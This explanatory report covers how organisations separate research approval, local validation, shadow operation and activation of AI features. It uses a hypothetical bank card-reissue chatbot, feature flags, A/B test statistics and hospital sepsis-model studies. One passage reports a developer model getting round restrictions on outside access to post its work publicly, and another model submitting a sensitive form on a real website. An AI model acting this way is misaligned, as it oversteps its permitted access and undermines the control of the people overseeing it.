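# Approval and activation in AI development: the steps between a research result and live use

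## What is the difference between approving a feature and making it available?

Approval is a judgement about a system, while availability is a fact about who can use it at a given moment. Several decisions can come between them. An organisation may ask whether a feature has met its research criteria, whether it works where people will use it, how it handles live inputs while its outputs are not used, and finally whether those outputs may affect anyone. Many organisations merge or skip some of these decisions, and software engineers, AI laboratories and governments use different words for them.

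A hypothetical bank has a support assistant, a chatbot built on a language model, that answers customers' questions. It passes requests for new cards to staff, who check the customer's identity, cancel the old card and order another. The bank handles one million of these requests a month and wants the assistant to reissue cards by itself. While a wrong answer to a question wastes a customer's time, a wrong reissue cancels a working card and might send a new one to a thief. At this volume, a mistake in one request in a thousand would affect a thousand people a month.

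The bank's researchers first write down what the feature must achieve, then test it on requests whose right answers they know. When it passes, the head of research signs off. This research approval means that the feature has met its research criteria and the bank may consider it for use.

The next step is local validation, which means testing the exact version and configuration in the setting where the bank will use it, or on data from that setting. Testers connect the assistant to a copy of the card system, with the same instructions and identity checks that customers would encounter. They can also run it on last month's recorded requests, a method called replay.

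In shadow operation, the assistant receives live requests, but staff still handle every one. The software logs the action the assistant selects, such as cancelling a card and posting a new one to the address on file, and blocks it from reaching the card system.

Activation starts when the software allows that choice. The activation authority is the person or body entitled to decide whether activation begins, widens or stops.

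| State | What the bank decides | Who decides | Evidence | What changes in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research approval | Whether the feature meets its research criteria | Head of research | Results on test requests with known answers | Nothing outside the research team |
| Local validation | Whether this version works with the bank's own systems and requests | Testers in the card department | Trials on a copy of the card system; replay | Nothing for customers |
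| Shadow operation | Whether the feature's choices on live requests are good enough to propose activation | Head of the card department | The assistant's logged choices beside those of staff | Live customer data reach the feature and servers carry more load; no card changes |
| Activation | Whether the choices may take effect, and for whom | The bank's risk committee, as activation authority | Results of the earlier steps; a working way to switch the feature off | Old cards stop working and new ones go into the post |
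| Availability | Nothing further | Nobody in particular | The live settings, and a trial request from the customer's position | This customer can, or cannot, get a card from the assistant now |

Each of the first four rows ends in a gate, a point where a named person or body must decide, on stated evidence, whether the system may move to the next step. A meeting where nobody objects does not count as a gate. Availability has no gate of its own because it depends on settings, permissions, region and capacity together. Months after the committee's approval, the assistant may still transfer a customer to a human because she is abroad or shares an account.

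### Installing code and releasing it

Web engineers worked out how to separate the two in the 2000s, for reasons that had little to do with what AI developers now call safety. Someone who installs a new version of a desktop program gets its new features at once. A web company runs the program on its own servers, so it can keep new code there for as long as it likes before any visitor uses it.

*Patterns*, an undated Continuous Delivery page by Jez Humble, co-author of the book *Continuous Delivery*, describes a 2005 project in which installing a new version took tens of minutes. Humble's team set up the new version beside the old one and then switched the traffic across, so users lost less than a second of service. The team could also switch back the same way. Returning to the previous version or setting after a fault is called a rollback, and it does not undo effects already caused. The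 bank could restore the old assistant within seconds, but every card the new one had cancelled would stay cancelled.

In 2008, Facebook was worried about launching its Chat feature, which was about to go from no users to 70 million practically overnight. Facebook (2008), an engineering post about Chat, describes a "dark launch" in which people's ordinary pages connected to the chat servers, looked up which friends were online and simulated sending messages, while nothing new appeared on the screen. The photo site Flickr did much the same, according to Kitchen Soap's *convincing management that cooperation and collaboration was worth it* (2012), a blog post. The code for a new feature made all its calls to the servers behind the site and threw the results away, and engineers could adjust the share of traffic that made those calls.

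The dark launch is a forerunner of shadow operation, but the two are used to test different things. An engineer who wants to know whether the servers can handle the load can throw the results away. The bank needs to know whether the assistant picked the right card, so it has to keep the results and compare them with what staff did.

By February 2012, Humble had made "Decouple deployment and release" the second of four rules in *Four Principles of Low-Risk Software Releases*. In *Patterns* he says the aim is to "separate the technical decision to deploy from the business decision to launch". Different people can then make the two decisions at different times and on different evidence. Humble treats the launch decision as commercial, but for a feature that cancels bank cards it is also a decision about harm, and separating deployment from release does not supply evidence about that harm.

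### How a feature flag works

Teams mostly control a feature's availability with a feature flag, a setting that turns installed code on or off for some or all users without installing new code. In *10 deploys per day*, a talk about Flickr, Allspaw and Hammond (2009) listed uses for these flags, including private trials, dark launches and emergency switches.

Flickr's *Flipping Out*, a post by the engineer Ross Harmes, shows the device in a few lines of code. The program looks up a named setting and runs the new feature if the setting is true. Otherwise, it does what it did before. Flickr kept the setting false on its public servers and true for its developers. To launch the feature, somebody changed "false" to "true", and code that had been on the servers for months began to run. Flickr also had a version, called a flipper, that controlled features for individual users.

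In *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, Hodgson (2017) calls the place where code can take either of two paths a toggle point. A separate piece of code, the toggle router, chooses the path using a stored configuration and, if engineers want, details of the request, such as who is making it. In his worked example, a team rewrites a core routine of a simulation game but keeps the old one alongside it, and automated tests exercise both. The team then turns on the new routine in the live game for its own staff, whom the router recognises by a browser cookie, and later for a random 1% of players. Once the figures for that 1% look no worse than everyone else's, the team changes the configuration to turn the new routine on for all players.

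The 1% stage is a canary release, in which the team activates the feature for a small share of users or traffic and watches how it performs before expanding it. The right share and observation time depend on how rare the fault they are worried about is.

In the bank's assistant, the toggle point would come just after the program recognises a request for a new card. The request goes to staff if the flag is off, and the assistant's choice goes to the card system if it is on. Shadow operation needs a third setting, which sends the request to staff and records the assistant's choice in the log.

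The flag makes a separate activation decision possible, but it doesn't ensure that anyone makes that decision properly. Anyone who can edit the configuration can activate the feature, regardless of the bank's rules about its risk committee. Harmes welcomed being able to do this by changing one word, with no new code, but someone who has misread an email can do it just as easily.

### Approved but off, on but never approved

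Approved features are often unavailable to particular users or at particular times. Hodgson mentions product managers who hold back finished, tested features to fit a marketing campaign. He also worked with an online retailer that could switch off many non-critical features of its purchasing flow just before a busy product launch. Some feature flags open a feature only to paying customers, and these may stay in place for years.

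AI developers can approve a whole model for use and later make it unavailable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model built to work alone for long periods, then paused access after seeing unwanted behaviour. During the pause, staff could not use the model even though the company had earlier given them permission. The company restored limited access after adding safeguards.

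The dangerous case is the reverse, in which a feature is on although nobody approved it. Ordinary engineering habits can lead to this in several ways. Hodgson says that teams that use flags to merge their work early will ship unfinished and untested code to live servers, though that code may never run. Until the code is finished, only a setting keeps it from the public. Harmes said that Flickr restricted this practice to its development team because things occasionally went badly wrong, and that he could easily imagine half-built code corrupting all of a user's data.

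A single flag can also control too many features. Hodgson describes an online shop that puts a new order-cancellation link behind one flag for its entire "next-generation" programme. Anyone who turns on that flag to get another improvement also turns on order cancellation. If the bank put card reissue behind a flag called "new assistant", an employee who wanted only the friendlier greeting would also activate the power to cancel cards. Hodgson suggests giving each decision, such as whether to show the cancellation link, its own named function, so that engineers can later change what controls it in one place.

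A live system can also drift from its approved version. Suppose the committee approves the third version of the assistant and the bank switches it on. A month later, an engineer replaces the underlying model with a fourth version and leaves the flag on. The approval is still on file, but it covers the third version, which is no longer running.

Sometimes no flag is involved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports tests that were meant to be isolated, but in which a misconfiguration connected models to the open internet. The models could therefore act on real systems, although nobody had decided that they should.

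The bank has to keep both the approval file and the settings and compare them for each version, because the file shows only what was approved and the settings show only what is running.

### Two meanings of "deployment"

The vocabulary makes this distinction harder to follow. *Decoupling deployment from release* (2016), a recommendation from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, reserves "deployment" for putting a change onto servers or other infrastructure, and "release" for giving a changed feature to end users. An engineer who follows that advice can truthfully say that the bank has deployed card reissue even though every customer still talks to a person.

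The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, uses "deployed" in almost the opposite sense. Its glossary counts an AI system as deployed once it is in operation and people can put it to real use. By this definition, the bank has not deployed the feature until somebody can use it. The report's account of the stages of development adds that deployment may be internal, for the developer's own use, or external. It also uses "model release" in a way that a web engineer would not expect, to mean giving others access to the base model, either as a download or through a programming interface.

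The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used a third wording, defining deployment as implementing AI systems in real-world applications, products or services "where they can serve requests". Under that definition, a feature that is installed with its flag off might or might not count as deployed.

"We test every model before deployment" may mean before engineers install the model, before staff use it, or only before the public can access it. Statutes add their own definitions of deployment. A reader who assumes the wrong meaning may believe in a safeguard that does not exist.

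From here on, this report uses *install* for what engineers do with code, and *activation* for letting a system's outputs affect real people or systems, whether for staff, a small group or everyone. "Deployment" appears only in two terms that AI developers use, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, has a heading for each. Internal deployment means that a developer's own staff or systems use its model for real work. External deployment means making a model available to customers, selected partners or the public.

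### Why staff use is already activation

Software companies have long released new software to their own employees first. Humble describes how Facebook sent each new version to a small set of servers that only employees reached, then to a couple of thousand servers that handled a small percentage of users, and then to the rest. Hodgson calls early staff access the "Champagne Brunch", after the idiom of a company "drinking its own champagne", or using its own product. This is sensible for a page layout because it takes almost no extra effort and employees who see a broken page complain about it.

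Card reissue is different because its errors can affect customers even when only the bank's employees use the feature. The bank might first switch it on for employees, who also hold accounts there. If the assistant wrongly cancels an employee's card, the employee loses the use of it, as any other customer would. If employees use the assistant to handle telephone calls, a customer who has never had access to the feature can also lose her card. Activation therefore depends on where the outputs go, and very little on who is using the assistant.

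Until recently the public could only guess at how this worked inside AI companies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, described it as plausible that companies could use advanced systems internally with minimal scrutiny, but acknowledged that there was no public evidence for or against this. Bengio and colleagues still listed internally deployed systems among the things outsiders know least about.

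Reports from developers have since shown that a model can affect outsiders before any outsider can use it. OpenAI found that limited staff use of its long-running model revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. In one internal evaluation, the model got round restrictions on outside access and posted its work to a public code repository. The company quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which its model Claude acted on real websites, including one kind in which it submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases minimal. The companies chose what to publish, and both accounts mix formal tests with everyday staff work, so they cannot show how often staff use goes wrong.

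OpenAI found its problems through limited, monitored use, and the company argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. That is a good reason to make approval for staff use easy to get, though some might object to requiring it at all. An activation authority could let twenty employees try card reissue on limited evidence, provided that it has decided whose cards will be affected, who will monitor the trial and who can turn the feature off. If it has not decided these things, the employees are using an activated system that the bank still lists as a test.

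## What does research approval establish?

Research approval establishes that one version of a feature met stated criteria in a set of tests. People often take it to mean more, partly because organisations use "approved" for three different decisions.

### Three decisions called approval

Researchers get permission to do the research before they have any results. At a university, an ethics committee gives it. At the bank, the data protection office might let researchers use a year of customers' past requests. This permission covers how researchers treat people and their data. It does not establish whether the assistant works, because nobody has tested it yet.

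Journal reviewers and colleagues at an internal presentation accept a result when they judge it to be sound. In 2023 the *Journal of Consumer Research* published a finding, from a test with 919 visits, that rounding the corners of web page elements raised the click rate by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the comparison on three websites, each with 1.9 to 2.9 million users. They measured gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant.

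Accepted data can also turn out to be faulty. *TEA-Time* (2026) uses an archive of 32,487 headline tests from the website Upworthy. An audit of the archive after its publication found that for several months a misconfigured cache had shown visitors one headline at a time instead of choosing at random for each visitor. The archive's maintainers estimate that this affected about 22% of the tests.

Research approval is a weak recommendation to use a feature. It means the bank *may consider* letting this version of the assistant reissue cards. Like any recommendation to use a feature, it has to name a purpose and the people the feature is for. If an email says that card reissue "has approval", a product manager could easily mistake the data protection office's permission for a verdict on the assistant's accuracy.

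### What the approval record should contain

A written record prevents most of this confusion. Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026), in *AI Application Operations*, drew up a framework from workshops with Swedish companies, public agencies and research institutes. In it, teams set thresholds in advance for each stage from proof of concept to rollout, and treat them as provisional until the application is in real use. The bank's record might look like this:

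| Entry | The bank's record for card reissue |
|---|---|
| Exact version | The model's dated release and a fingerprint of the assistant's code |
| Prompts and tools | The full text of the instructions; the assistant may look up an account, cancel a card and order one, but may not change an address |
| Intended use | Lost, stolen or damaged cards, on personal accounts with one holder, for customers who ask by chat |
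| Test and threshold, dated before the first run | No wrong cancellation in 3,000 past requests picked at random |
| Known failures | In trials with invented requests, the assistant cancelled the wrong card when a customer had two and described one by its colour |
| Conditions | Staff handle customers with more than one card, and anyone whose address changed in the past 30 days |
| Expiry | Six months, or any change to the model, instructions or tools |

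The first entry needs more than the model's name, because a supplier can change the model behind a name. The date on the threshold matters because people are good at excusing results they dislike. Rydberg (2026) warns in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* that a team that decides what counts as harm only after seeing the results will explain every harm away.

A good test result may also prove little. An assistant that gets one request in a thousand wrong has only about a 5% chance of handling 3,000 random requests without a mistake (0.999^3000), so a clean run is decent evidence that the true error rate is lower than that. But at the bank's volume, an assistant that passed could still wrongly cancel hundreds of cards every month. The risk committee can therefore reasonably refuse to switch it on, even if the head of research truthfully reports that it met its criteria.

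### The argument from approval to activation

The general case for treating activation as a further decision goes like this:

1. The evidence behind an approval covers one version, in one configuration, on one population, at one time.
2. Activation can change any of these.
3. Activation also exposes people who took no part in the approval.
4. So approval alone does not justify activation.

How much this matters depends on the feature. For card reissue, a change of version is the easiest concern to address. If the bank keeps a copy of the model it tested, an engineer can check whether the version has changed by comparing the fingerprint in the record with the one on the server.

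Configuration is harder to check in research. In the tests, the command to cancel a card might have only returned a success message. The real card system might cancel the card but fail to reply, so the assistant tries again and orders a second card. Researchers could not have seen this problem without connecting the assistant to the real system or a faithful copy.

The strongest premise here is that live requests differ from the ones researchers test. Researchers need requests with known answers, so they tend to leave out cases where staff disagreed or the customer gave up. Activation also changes who writes to the bank. Once thieves learn that a chatbot can post them a card, they will try one story after another until something works, and last year's requests contain few such attempts. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) makes a similar division, in which offline tests catch failures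 that developers already know about and live monitoring detects new failures and shifts in the inputs.

Time matters less than one might expect, at least for ordinary product changes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, who largely agreed that an effect may grow or shrink over time but rarely changes from good to bad. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months.

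There are exceptions, particularly for changes to the quality of what people see. Facebook removed some quality controls from its ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. All these comparisons begin with results from real users, so they cannot show how long a laboratory result lasts. They also measure how people use a service, so the bank can infer little from them about how quickly thieves learn.

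The premise about exposure is a moral one. A customer whose card stops working did not choose the threshold and may not know that there was a test. The same is true of every procedure at the bank, including the one staff follow now, so exposure does not make activation wrong. But it does raise the question of whether these customers should bear the errors that remain, which the research criteria leave out and the head of research did not answer.

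Activation can change these things but doesn't have to, so approval leaves open whether it does. Sometimes an engineer can find out in five minutes by comparing two version numbers.

### How often approved ideas help real users

Web companies have the best evidence on how favoured ideas perform with real users. They run A/B tests, also called online experiments, which randomly assign users to the existing version or a changed one and compare what the two groups do. Because one group uses the changed version live, an A/B test is already activation, usually on a small scale. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* describes live tests that usually start with 0.1% of people.

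In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) collected success rates from several companies, mostly published between 2006 and 2020. They warn that the companies count differently and that the figures are only rough estimates. More recent figures from the music service Spotify appear in its *Beyond Winning* (September 2025) and in Schultzberg's *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), which analyzes 1,296 Spotify experiments.

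| Company | Share that succeeded | What counted as success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | An improvement in the main measure, as the company judged it | Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer |
| Bing | 15% | The same | Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | The same | Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer |
| Airbnb search | 8% | The same | Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer |
| Spotify, the two units that run about 80% of its experiments | 12% | At least one target measure improved significantly, and no measure showed signs of getting worse | Spotify |
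| Spotify, experiments of all kinds | 23% of comparisons | A target measure improved, if there was one, and every measure the team wanted to protect passed its check | Schultzberg |

Spotify's two rates differ partly because Schultzberg included rollouts, in which a team already intends to ship a change and only checks that nothing gets worse. Google reports 16,871 live experiments and 4,781 launches in Search for 2023, the same year as its 0.1% figure. Dividing launches by experiments would be a mistake, because a single launch can take several experiments.

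An idea can fail to improve things without making them worse. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report that at Microsoft, one third of ideas produced a significant improvement, one third made no significant difference and one third made things significantly worse.

Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* (May 2026) reports that teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent damage to secondary measures such as crash rates and retention, and that no offline evaluation had flagged that damage. Rydberg, writing on the blog of the testing product that Spotify sells, adds that every feature had already passed internal review. But he also says the 42% includes features that merely failed to improve their target, so the share that did harm may be smaller.

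Some ideas that appear to succeed in tests do so by luck. Suppose a company tries 1,000 ideas, of which 100 truly help. With the usual settings, its tests will detect about 80 of these. Of the 900 ideas that do nothing, about 22 will show a significant improvement by chance. Roughly 22 of the 102 apparent winners, or 22%, are then false, the figure Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer give for a company with a 10% success rate. Berman and Van den Bulte (2022), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, found a similar rate in 2,766 real experiments, where between 18% and 25% of the results that were significant at the 5% level reflected no effect. Research teams face the same problem. If a team tries twenty prompts and reports the best score, that score is probably partly due to luck.

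Some collections of tests show higher success rates. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) draws on a library of 546 tests from an agency that improves commercial websites. The changed version won 257 (76%) of the 337 tests with a clear winner. That rate excludes the rest of the library, and an agency's tests may not be typical of what companies try. Spotify attributes its low rate partly to years of optimisation, which have left few easy improvements.

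The figures show that people who know a product well are poor at predicting how users will respond to a change in it. They don't show that 88% of approved AI features will fail, because most of these experiments tested small changes to mature products, and an internal review at a web company may be much lighter than a research approval with written thresholds.

*Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (Schultzberg and Ottens, 2024) distinguishes whether a change does what the team intended from whether it causes the outcome the team wanted. A music service, for example, can verify that a change recommends more relevant songs without knowing whether it makes people stay with the service. Research tests mostly check whether a change does what was intended. The bank's researchers can verify that the assistant picks the right card, but not that customers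 will understand the message telling them which card has stopped working.

### When a thorough research review is enough

Some developers think that a good enough research review makes the later gates redundant. For example, *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, a November 2026 post by Spotify, begins with teams building AI features who want to skip slow A/B tests and decide from offline evaluations.

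There is some evidence that offline tests can predict live results. *Squoosh Bench* (2026) tested a forecasting model, UX-1, on 318 completed website experiments, and it predicted 267 of the results correctly. It predicted that the changed page would win in 126 cases, and was right in 118 of them. *A/B Agent* (2026) used a language model to score proposed changes offline. On the two measures the paper highlights, the scores correlated with live results at between 0.67 and 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. The overall score would rank a change that had helped above one that had hurt about 87% of the time.

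If forecasts like these remain accurate for new kinds of change, they will justify skipping some live tests. Spotify leaves open the possibility that offline evaluations will eventually take over part of what experiments do now. But a forecast of an A/B test covers only what the test measures, so both will miss any harm that nobody measured. A shop that launched all 126 favoured pages without a trial would have launched eight that did not win, which would probably have been tolerable. A single weakness that thieves discover and share is a more serious risk for the bank.

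A review can also be thorough because it already includes the later steps. If the bank's researchers did local validation and shadow operation as part of their research, the bank can reasonably skip repeating those tests, but it still has to decide whether the assistant may cancel cards.

The objection holds for small, reversible changes to an unchanged setting. Suppose the bank wants to reword the fixed greeting that its program prints before the model receives any text. The model, the tools and the customers stay the same. The worst likely result is an awkward sentence, which the bank can fix by restoring the old greeting. One colleague's review is enough, and a separate activation meeting would only add delay. Spotify, which argues strongly for live experiments, accepts that not every change needs the same evidence.

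The exception does not cover card reissue, because both the setting and its effects must be reversible. A change of a few words can also have a large effect. If the engineer adds "resolve requests quickly" to the model's instructions, the assistant may handle every request differently, including one from a thief who claims to be in a hurry.

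## Why validate again where the feature will be used?

Research approval covers the assistant as the researchers ran it, so someone still has to test it as customers will use it. "Local validation" can mean testing in the developer's own test system or testing at the place of use, and the two kinds of testing find different faults.

The developer's test system is usually a staging environment, a copy of the live system where engineers can try software without touching real accounts. In the bank's copy, the customers are invented and the card system sends out no cards. Testers there might discover that the command for ordering a card has been renamed since the researchers wrote their tests, or that the assistant's account has no permission to read addresses. They can also check how the assistant handles a customer who changes her mind halfway through.

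A staging test doesn't cover everything, but a bank that builds its own assistant can easily miss this because the same people may run both kinds of test. The difference is clearer when one organisation builds the system and another uses it. Suppose the bank sells its assistant to a credit union. The credit union's members may be older and describe a lost card differently. Its card system may take a day to register a cancellation, its accounts may let the assistant open records that the bank kept closed, and nobody may be on duty at night to take the cases the assistant passes on. Even a year of testing in the bank's own staging environment might not reveal any of these problems.

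### Testing with synthetic customers

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, runs a real chat agent much like the hypothetical one. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, describe how the bank tests a new version before any customer meets it. Most of them work for Nubank and two work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator, so both companies have an interest in a good result. Their procedure has five steps:

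1. The team states a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, such as that a new prompt will reduce needless transfers to human staff. It also fixes the criterion for passing.
2. The simulator puts the current version of the agent through a set of conversations with synthetic customers, played by a language model.
3. The simulator does the same with the candidate version, using the same settings.
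4. The same automatic judges score both sets of conversations.
5. If the comparison meets the criterion, the team marks the candidate "eligible for live A/B testing". If it doesn't, the team revises the change or thinks again.

Each synthetic customer has a problem and a writing style, and replies to the agent's latest message. When the agent calls a tool, for example to look up a card, the simulator intercepts the call and a language model makes up an answer in the right format. These answers have to stay consistent. If the first lookup shows that a card is in the post, the second should too, unless something has happened in between. The conversation ends when the customer has got what she wanted or clearly can't get it, or when the conversation reaches a length limit.

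The activation authority still has to decide whether to run the live test, since it affects real customers. The method is meant to find differences big enough to affect that decision, and Nubank uses the live test to settle smaller ones.

To see how far they could trust the simulator, Alcobaça and colleagues tested it on four versions of an older agent, Card Delivery, that had all served real customers. For each version, they compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones that they had not used to set up the simulator. A language model marked each conversation as a pass or fail on five points, including whether the agent had mishandled a reissue. The scores below are average failure rates, so lower is better.

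| Version | Main features | Real conversations | Simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tools for questions about a customer's delivery | 0.408 | 0.331 |
| 2 | Card selection; a block on recent duplicate reissues | 0.437 | 0.556 |
| 3 | A newer model; new rules on routing and short answers | 0.363 | 0.338 |
| 4 | A newer model again; tools to look up and change the delivery address | 0.297 | 0.303 |

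The simulator identified the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the two in the middle. Across the four versions, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.74. A cruder simulator based on simple prompting had a correlation of −0.09 and ranked the best version last. Four pairs of unrelated scores would reach 0.74 about one time in eight, so the result is weak evidence that the simulator can rank versions in general. It is better evidence that the simulator can identify a bad version, although it considerably underrated version 2.

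The synthetic customers also wrote too much. They typically wrote 111 words over six messages in a conversation, while real customers wrote 19 words over three. Nubank's specialists read 100 transcripts and correctly identified 77 as real or simulated. An agent that does well with a patient customer who explains everything might still fail with one who types "card gone" and stops replying.

Nubank later used the method to develop Card Management, a successor to Card Delivery that handles more kinds of request. In a live A/B test, Card Management's customer recommendation score (the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors in a survey) was 36.69 points higher than Card Delivery's. The share of sessions that customers finished without asking for a person was also 4.90 percentage points higher.

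In a later test, Nubank replaced the model underneath Card Management. The self-service rate rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in the recommendation score. The team had picked the new model after trying 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, which would have been hard to justify with real customers. In the simulations, the new model failed a check on retrieving information in 35.2% of conversations, against 2.4% for the old one. The team reduced these failures by rewriting the prompt before the live test.

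Candidates chosen this way therefore did well with real customers. It is unclear how much the simulator contributed, because Card Management differed from Card Delivery in much more than how Nubank had tested it, and both sides of the later test had been through the simulator. Neither measure would necessarily reveal a wrong cancellation, since a customer may leave the chat satisfied and only later discover that the agent cancelled a working card.

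The main limit is that the tools are simulated. Alcobaça and colleagues state that their method does not test the behaviour of the real systems behind the tools, delays, stored records or side effects. The screening did catch failed tool calls and a set-up that lacked the component for reading tool calls. But the real card system might cancel a card and then fail to reply, so that the assistant tries again and orders a second card. Tests with simulated replies would not reveal this problem. To find it, the bank needs a staging environment with a working copy of the card system that actually cancels test cards and sometimes responds late.

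### What hospitals found when they tested the Epic sepsis model

Even a perfect staging environment is the developer's own, so tests there can miss problems that appear where the feature is used. The best-documented case comes from hospitals. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, also supplies a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on close to 40,000 stays at their own hospital.

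The researchers measured accuracy with the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model also missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

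*Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites the Epic model as an example of the usual lesson that a model tested on one population may fail on another. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave a different explanation, based on how Epic defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset by when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that doctors are already worried. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but Epic had measured something of little use to a hospital hoping for an early warning. A careful reader of its definitions might have noticed this without testing the model on any patients.

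Location also matters. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) applied one definition of sepsis at four US health systems. The original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four.

Wong and colleagues mainly studied the second version, which Epic released in 2022 and which hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. In their study of 227,091 hospital visits, the second version performed better than the original at all four systems.

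| Health system | AUROC | Score at which alerts catch 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

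Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, which this time was about right. A hospital that knew only that number would still have had to guess where to set the alert threshold. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Epic recommends starting evaluation at 25, which would also have been too high for Michigan and would have given the other three more alerts than they needed to reach 60%.

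Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising patients who arrive with sepsis than those who develop it in hospital, who are harder to identify. At Emory, 71.5% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% at Michigan.

The last column of the table concerns workflow. In the first hour of a visit, the new version gives no reliable score until the laboratory has returned a blood count. At Michigan, 30.1% of sepsis patients met the definition within that hour and before the result came back, so the model could not have warned anyone about them. Wong and colleagues left these patients out of their other figures, so those figures make the model look somewhat better than it is. The share of patients missed this way depends on how quickly a hospital draws and processes blood, which Epic can't measure from its own offices.

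All four systems had already activated the new version when they collected these data. An alert may have prompted staff to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, avoided this problem by running its locally trained copy silently before considering whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 on the same 198,494 visits, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was applied. With one of these definitions and an eight-hour horizon, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital that validates the model in its emergency department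 therefore learns rather little about the model's accuracy in intensive care.

The alert settings need testing too. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version, without retraining it, at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, and reported the results in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used the highest relevant score from each hospital stay. It was 0.62 when they checked, for each hour of a stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. They then muted further alerts for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, and the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They attribute this drop to early false alarms silencing later, correct warnings.

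Wong and colleagues recommend muting alerts because staff otherwise get far too many. Dutta and colleagues obtained 0.84 for individual scores over eight hours, using a locally trained model and a different averaging method, so the Tufts figures can't represent every hospital. But a ward that plans to mute alerts should test the model with muting on. None of these studies measured whether patients were more likely to survive.

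### What a regulator's clearance settles

A regulator may have examined a medical product before a hospital buys it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many devices for sale, including AI that reads scans. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to the American rules, explains that the FDA clears a device for specific uses, and that the manufacturer usually tests its performance on independent data representing the intended patients.

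Like the bank's research approval, clearance is limited to a product, a purpose and a population. The FDA doesn't know how old a particular hospital's scanners are, or whether anybody there will be free to respond at three in the morning. These facts can determine whether a good product helps or gets in the way, so the hospital has to decide for itself whether to use it. The physician Khalpey writes in *FDA clearance is a floor, not a verdict*, "Clearance earns a tool the right to be evaluated in your institution." He advises hospitals to run a cleared tool on their own labelled cases, see where it disagrees with their readers, and decide on that evidence.

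Clearance is useful even if every hospital has to test the product, because it saves each of them from having to show from scratch that the product can work at all, which few could do. Radiologists made a similar point when a manufacturer asked the FDA to exempt some imaging AI from review before sale. The American College of Radiology (2026) reported that its members feared the change would shift responsibility for safety to hospitals and practices without funding the work. Radiology providers already receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI.

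Radiologists have also begun to write down what they expect of sites that use AI. The American College of Radiology's *ACR SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, which the college's council approved in 2026, covers local acceptance testing and monitoring, and separately addresses AI that the FDA does not regulate.

### Sites that are too small to test

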